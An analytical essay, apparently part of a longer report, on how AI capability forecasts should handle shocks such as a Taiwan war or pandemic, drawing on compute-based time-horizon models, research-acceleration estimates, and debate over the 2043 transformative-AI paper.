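A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event does or does not happen. In the example, the forecaster would publish a median of five years if no major shock comes first, along with a 14% chance of such a shock.

This needs the least data, because the forecaster does not have to estimate how long a shock would delay the milestone. Readers can still calculate a range. If the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within five years without a shock, and the chance of no shock in that period is 86%, the overall chance is between 43% and 50%. The lower limit (0.86 × 0.5) applies if a shock always prevents the milestone from arriving on time, and the upper limit applies if a shock causes no delay.

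Readers who disagree about the probability of a shock can substitute their own without redoing the trend. But the forecast's condition has to be precise enough for everyone to agree whether it was met. "No war over Taiwan", for example, doesn't specify whether a two-week customs quarantine counts. The trend and its error bars should also come from data that exclude shocks such as wars and embargoes, because otherwise the forecast is not really conditional on peace.

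### From lost compute to delayed capability

The delays in the example were assumptions. For a milestone in AI capability, the forecaster has to estimate how far a loss of compute would set back the models themselves.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose a simple rule that capability grows in proportion to compute. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

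In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. So compute counts twice, and

growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

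where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too. The step from "depends on" to "is proportional to" rests on the observation that both series grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms are nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how much text each model had trained on. However, the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the comparison covered only two families.

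The forecast uses estimates of OpenAI's past research compute, reconstructed from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and the company's own spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With the slowdown, AI agents reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At an 80% success rate, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

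That scenario is a change in slope caused by budgets, but the same rule applies to a war. If capability depends only on compute, and compute doesn't reach the level projected for 2030 until 2032, then capability is also two years late.

The delay may be shorter at first. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms adjust immediately to a change in compute growth, but researchers could keep experimenting with the chips they have. The paper estimates that algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year. If compute stops growing for two years, and each year of experiments on a fixed number of chips adds the same absolute amount (β = 1 in the paper's equation), algorithms improve 3.5-fold over the two years instead of about 12-fold. That is one normal year of algorithmic progress, or about six months of total progress. Capability would be 18 months behind at the end of the halt, and the lag would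 later grow toward 24 months because researchers would have used up the easier ideas.

When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns among the largest models, they estimated that the slowdown would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

### What AI-assisted research changes

Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only limit on research. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Evidence from 2026 has weakened the case for the assumption, and therefore for the rule that capability falls behind exactly as far as compute does.

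The rule assumes steady growth, but growth has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, found that the time horizons of newer models were doubling about every three and a half months. Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four measures was faster than a straight trend since 2023. Its best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow a separate, steeper trend. If capability growth doubled but compute growth did not, c is not constant.

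Research labour also seems to matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

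Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because they are only one source of it. Experiments also need compute, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten. Kwa (2026) reached a lower bound of two from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, assuming the code is as good as before.

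Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and once this is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

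How much a compute shock slows AI progress depends on whether progress follows the amount of research compute or its growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the pace depends on the amount. In its model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, and more capable models make research up to ten times as fast. AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in every scientific field in about 18 months. If research compute stayed at its starting level throughout, the same equations would give about 31 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, which ties progress to compute growth, frozen compute would eventually stop progress altogether.

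The truth probably lies between these models. AI systems that do research need chips to run, so a shortage would limit both how many could run and how many experiments they could do, and the developer would have to trade one off against the other. For milestones a few years away, a delay somewhat shorter than the compute lag now seems the better central guess, with delays as long as the lag or longer treated as scenarios.

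### Common errors

Adding a jump to error bars that already include past shocks counts those shocks twice. In a record of 15 yearly changes with noise K of 0.15, an extra loss of 0.70 in one year raises the estimate of K to about 0.23. If the forecaster then adds a jump of 0.70 as well, the same war widens the forecast twice. Intervention analysis avoids this by estimating the effect of the known shock, removing it, and measuring the noise in what is left. A forecaster who keeps the historical error bars should add only the risk that exceeds the historical rate.

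Treating linked events as independent understates the uncertainty about how often rare events happen. Of Barro's 60 disasters, 47 belong to the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War. If all 60 were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly chance of a disaster would be about 1.4% to 2.1%. Barro also counts the three global shocks alone, which gives 3% a year, but three events in a century are compatible with anything from 0.8% to 7.8%. Nakamura and colleagues allow for the links between countries' disasters, and estimate that when a world disaster begins, each country has a 64% chance of being drawn in.

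A forecast of AI compute should put linked risks, such as an invasion of Taiwan and new export controls, in one scenario with one combined loss.

Forecasters may also assume full recovery without noticing. The textbook's model of air travel contains no permanent loss, so its fitted effect has to fade to zero whether or not traffic recovered. Traffic did recover, so the assumption was right in that case. But suppose a shock sets the flow of AI compute back 24 months, and half the remaining temporary gap closes each year. Four years later, the flow is less than two months behind its old trend if the whole loss is temporary, and almost 13 months behind if half of it is permanent.

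Nakamura and colleagues' estimate of recovery may be too fast for industrial damage, because they ruled out half-lives longer than about six and a half years before looking at the data. Japan's bombed cities took about that long to regain half of their lost population share.

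## Should trend forecasts state shock probabilities?

Few AI forecasts estimate the probability of wars or pandemics, either within the model or as a separate figure. The most explicit attempt is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote in 2023 for an essay contest on the future of AI. Readers soon raised many of the arguments for and against stating such probabilities.

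### Ten probabilities multiplied together

The contest asked how likely it was that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the cost limit at $25 an hour and listed ten conditions that would all have to be met. They estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones were met, then multiplied the ten probabilities.

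| Group | Conditions | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and industry | New algorithms (60%), fast learning (40%), cost under $25 an hour (16%), cheap robots (60%), enough chips and power (46%) | 1.1% |
| No long deliberate delay | By regulators (70%), because of AI itself (90%) | 63% |
| No long delay from outside shocks | War (70%), pandemics (90%), depressions (95%) | 60% |

The total is 0.4%.

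Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started their estimate of war risk from published forecasts. Six people with strong forecasting records had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which comes to 36% over 15 years at a constant rate. Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first leaned lower than these figures, but settled on 40% for any severe war by the end of 2042 because a country about to lose its markets and security to a rival's AI might attack. They guessed that such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying the technology past the deadline, so the overall chance of war causing such a delay was 30%.

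They gave natural and engineered pandemics a 5% chance each of causing a long enough delay. The figure for natural pandemics assumes a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak like the 1918 influenza. Marani and colleagues' estimate implies 0.75% if the risk triples. They counted one depression in about 200 years that had slowed American technology, and assumed that half of such depressions would delay AI past the deadline. US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

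A 40% chance of war by the end of 2042 is about 2.6% a year. That still seems reasonable, since it is slightly below the 3% to 5% a year that now seems reasonable for an invasion of Taiwan alone. But the three shocks hardly change the total probability, which would be 0.67% without them instead of 0.4%, because the technical conditions had already reduced it to about 1%.

### The deadline changes the risk

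Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expects the technology within 5 or 10 years to use much lower shock probabilities than theirs. They had assumed that AI would meet their definition only shortly before 2043, if at all, so a delay of a few years could make it miss the deadline. If AI were on course to meet the definition in 2030, a war would have to delay it by more than a decade to have the same effect.

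They also made estimates for 2100. The first two columns below spread the paper's 2043 risks evenly over the years and keep its other assumptions.

| Chance of no decisive delay | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 10 years | 2043 (paper) | 2100 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 91% | 83% | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 97% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions | 99% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| All three | 87% | 76% | 60% | 84% |

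Shocks matter most to forecasts with intermediate deadlines, because a near deadline leaves little time for a shock to happen and a distant one gives the industry decades to recover. A forecaster therefore cannot reuse a figure like 60% in a forecast with a different date.

### What became of the technical premises

The lowest of the ten figures, 16% for cost, came from a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that matching the brain's computation on 2023 chips might cost $1 million an hour, about 100,000 times too much. They expected better chips to close at most a factor of 100, so AI would have to work with at most a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave that about a 20% chance. They also thought AI lacked some fundamental algorithm, and that a machine that learned the way people do would need 20 to 30 years of experience to master skilled work.

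These premises are out of date for work done on a computer. AI agents learned to program within a few years, from text and from practice on huge numbers of tasks in parallel. In METR's data, their time horizons grow almost as fast when each task may cost only 1/32 of what a person would charge as they do without that limit. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord warns that people who extend the time-horizon trend are ignoring what the work costs, and he sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the newest agents is rising fast. Even so, companies use these agents in bulk, which they could not afford to do at $1 million an hour.

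Forecasters now expect much more capable AI much sooner. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already doubling the speed of software engineers at leading AI companies. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The 2043 paper's definition also requires cheap robots for physical work, which these forecasts do not cover.

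Other forecasts from 2023 also put human-level AI too late. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reports that a compute-based model by the researcher Tom Davidson originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives his original date as 2043 and also calls it too late.

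That is a correction of about ten years, while a 14% chance of a five-year delay moves the median of a five-year forecast by about five months. So far, AI forecasters have lost much more accuracy by misjudging trends than by leaving out shocks. But no shock since 2023 has stopped the supply of AI chips, so this record does not show how badly a trend forecast would fail if one did.

### Events that speed AI up

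In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had counted extreme events that could delay AI past 2043, such as a depression, but none that could speed it up. He named three: an international race to build AI, an economic boom that brings heavy investment into the industry, and an expensive early AI that makes key scientific breakthroughs.

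Suppose each has a 5% chance of getting AI to the goal by 2043 in a world that would otherwise have missed it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. In the paper's figures, the world has a 1% chance of being on track, and then a 38% chance of avoiding every delay. The total becomes

0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14

or 14%, more than 30 times the original answer. Sanders conceded that they had not explicitly given such events any probability, that including them leads to much higher numbers, and that doing so is very reasonable.

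The arithmetic is right, but 14% is probably too large a correction. Each 5% has to be the chance that the event both happens and makes up for everything still missing. If an AI race had a 40% chance of happening, a 5% figure would mean that one race in eight would close the whole gap. Ngo acknowledged that on the paper's numbers the world would often miss the date by decades, which makes it easier to fall off track than to get back on.

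The three events would also tend to happen together, since a race brings in investment. If they always did, the total chance would be about 5%. The paper had also already allowed for some of them. Its 46% estimate for chips and power assumes that the world builds factories much faster than it does today, and it considers and rejects the idea that early AI would greatly speed up research. Still, Ngo's point holds with much smaller numbers, since a 1% chance for each event gives a total of about 3%.

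Two of Ngo's three events have since partly happened. Investment in AI has boomed, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. AI progress caused both, so neither is an outside shock. Outside events that speed up AI are harder to name. World War II, which accompanied the arrival of electronic computing, is one candidate, though computing might have taken off without it.

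The effect of leaving out favourable events depends on how likely the milestone was to begin with. The table applies the paper's 60% for avoiding outside shocks and Ngo's 14% to three starting probabilities.

| Chance on trend | With harmful shocks | With harmful and helpful events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 50% | 30% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 55% |

Helpful events can change the outcome only in futures where the milestone would otherwise have come too late. A forecaster who thinks a milestone very unlikely by a given date must therefore think hard about them, while one who thinks it very likely can almost ignore them. (The 60% is too low for the last row, because a milestone that likely is usually due well before the deadline.)

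Ngo also pointed out that the war figure conflicts with the earlier condition on chips and power. If the world had built enough chip factories to meet that condition, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders replied that they might have relied too much on where factories stood at the time.

### The case for publishing a number

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters may exclude outside shocks from a model, but should say so clearly and, if the chance of a shock is significant, estimate it. Readers who see no mention of war will probably take the forecast as an unconditional prediction, which would imply that the probability of war is zero.

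The post also criticizes AI forecasters for treating a conflict over Taiwan as a fight about AI. In one scenario it cites, China blockades the island only in 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. A war over older disputes could start years earlier.

The case for stating shock probabilities gets stronger as forecasts reach further into the future. The post says that ignoring a war unrelated to AI was fairly reasonable when many people expected an AI takeoff in 2027, but became less so when some forecasters moved their dates into the 2030s. Those dates have since moved earlier again. At 3% to 5% a year, the chance of an invasion before the end of 2027 is also about 3% to 5%, and chips already in data centres would keep running. By the post's reasoning, a forecast for 2027 therefore needs little more than a sentence stating its assumptions, but a forecast that extends further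 still needs a probability for the later years.

### The case against

A single probability can obscure how little anyone knows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite 15-year risks of a Taiwan conflict from 36% to 71%. They got the 71% by treating poll results as yearly probabilities, but the polls measured the share of international relations scholars, 6% to 11%, who expected China to use force within a year. They call their final 40% for war a "subjective judgment call", yet they multiply by it as they would by a measured quantity.

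Another risk is that readers count the same delay twice. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A reader who added a five-year war delay to that forecast could not tell whether its allowance for unknown problems already covered the delay. The extra five years would also make little visible difference to a range that runs from 2027 to 2085.

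Some readers also want to know what happens if nothing interferes. Ngo would usually leave regulation out of such estimates because he wants to tell people what will happen if they do nothing. A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs that forecast. If the forecast already included a 30% chance of regulation, it would depend partly on a guess about what that government will decide.

This argument applies much better to regulation than to war. Legislators can choose whether to slow AI down, but most of them have no control over whether China blockades Taiwan, so they need a forecast that assumes no new rules but includes the chance of a blockade.

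The same forecaster is seldom good at predicting both AI progress and geopolitical shocks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. This is a reason for AI forecasters to publish a trend forecast without shocks and to include odds of war from specialists, rather than leave the odds out.

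### What forecasters do now

The AI Futures Project has changed its practice more than once. Its model simulates how compute, researchers and AI systems themselves advance AI capabilities. The December 2025 version let compute growth slow as the industry ran short of chips, money or energy. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* found no mention of a conflict in the group's overall forecasts.

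AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* stated that the forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The group explained that its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had assumed no such slowdowns. Readers had therefore been comparing forecasts based on different assumptions.

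The November forecast uses a narrower condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That covers regulation and an agreed pause, but it does not clearly cover a blockade of Taiwan, which would slow AI without anyone deciding to slow it. The difference is small for a predicted date in 2027 but would matter for one in 2035.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, forecast when developers would have enough compute to train transformative AI, which he defined by effects such as world output rising 30% above its previous peak in a single year. Assuming no war, depression, strict regulation or coordinated delay, he expected this within about 15 years. After he allowed for those events and for errors in the model, his median estimate was 20 to 30 years.

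Barnett had stated which delays his forecast allowed for, so a reader could check the numbers. Davidson's model, which assumes no such delays, gave a 28% chance of full automation by 2030 on optimistic settings, while Barnett gave transformative AI a 2% chance. The reader argued that there was at least a 20% chance of no serious interference. Multiplying that by Davidson's figure gives about 6%, so delays alone could not explain the gap. Barnett agreed that 3% to 6% would have been more reasonable and raised his estimate to 5%.

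Epoch AI keeps shocks out of its trend estimates. For instance, the interval on its price-performance trend reflects uncertainty in past data, not the chance of a future war. When the Strait of Hormuz closed, Epoch analysed the effects on AI separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that growth at current rates is feasible until around 2030, which could be true even if a war stopped that growth in 2028.

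### Who needs the number

Measurements of past growth and studies of whether growth is physically possible do not need a shock probability. Feasibility studies should state their assumptions, because readers easily mistake "could continue" for "will continue".

For dated predictions, the answer depends on whether the reader would lose more if AI came early or late. In the earlier example, a milestone is five years away on trend, and a shock would delay it by another five years. The last two columns correspond to yearly war risks of 3% and 5%.

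| | No shock | 14% chance of shock | 23% chance of shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives within 3 years | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| Milestone has not arrived after 8 years | 7% | 18% | 24% |

A regulator who must have safety rules ready before the milestone cares about the first row. Leaving out the war risk makes an early arrival look slightly more likely, so the error would, if anything, lead the regulator to prepare too soon. A trend forecast with a clearly stated condition is enough for this regulator.

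The second row matters to a lender financing data centres that will pay off only if the milestone arrives within eight years. Under the trend forecast, the chance of a loss is 7%. Adding a war risk of 3% a year raises it to 18%, and a risk of 5% a year raises it to 24%. The objection about false precision fails, at least for this lender, because if the true risk is anywhere from 3% to 5% a year, using either figure gives a result closer to the truth than leaving war out.

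Some decisions, such as whether to pay for chip factories outside Taiwan or for larger gas reserves on the island, require estimates of how likely a war is and how large the losses would be. A trend forecast that assumes peace doesn't include those estimates.

A forecast for all these readers would state its policy assumption separately from the risk of shocks. An invented example is: "Median 2031 if governments do not slow AI down and Taiwan keeps exporting chips, with a 14% to 23% chance that an invasion stops those exports first." A regulator could use the first half, a lender could combine both halves, and anyone with better information about China could replace the probability range with their own.
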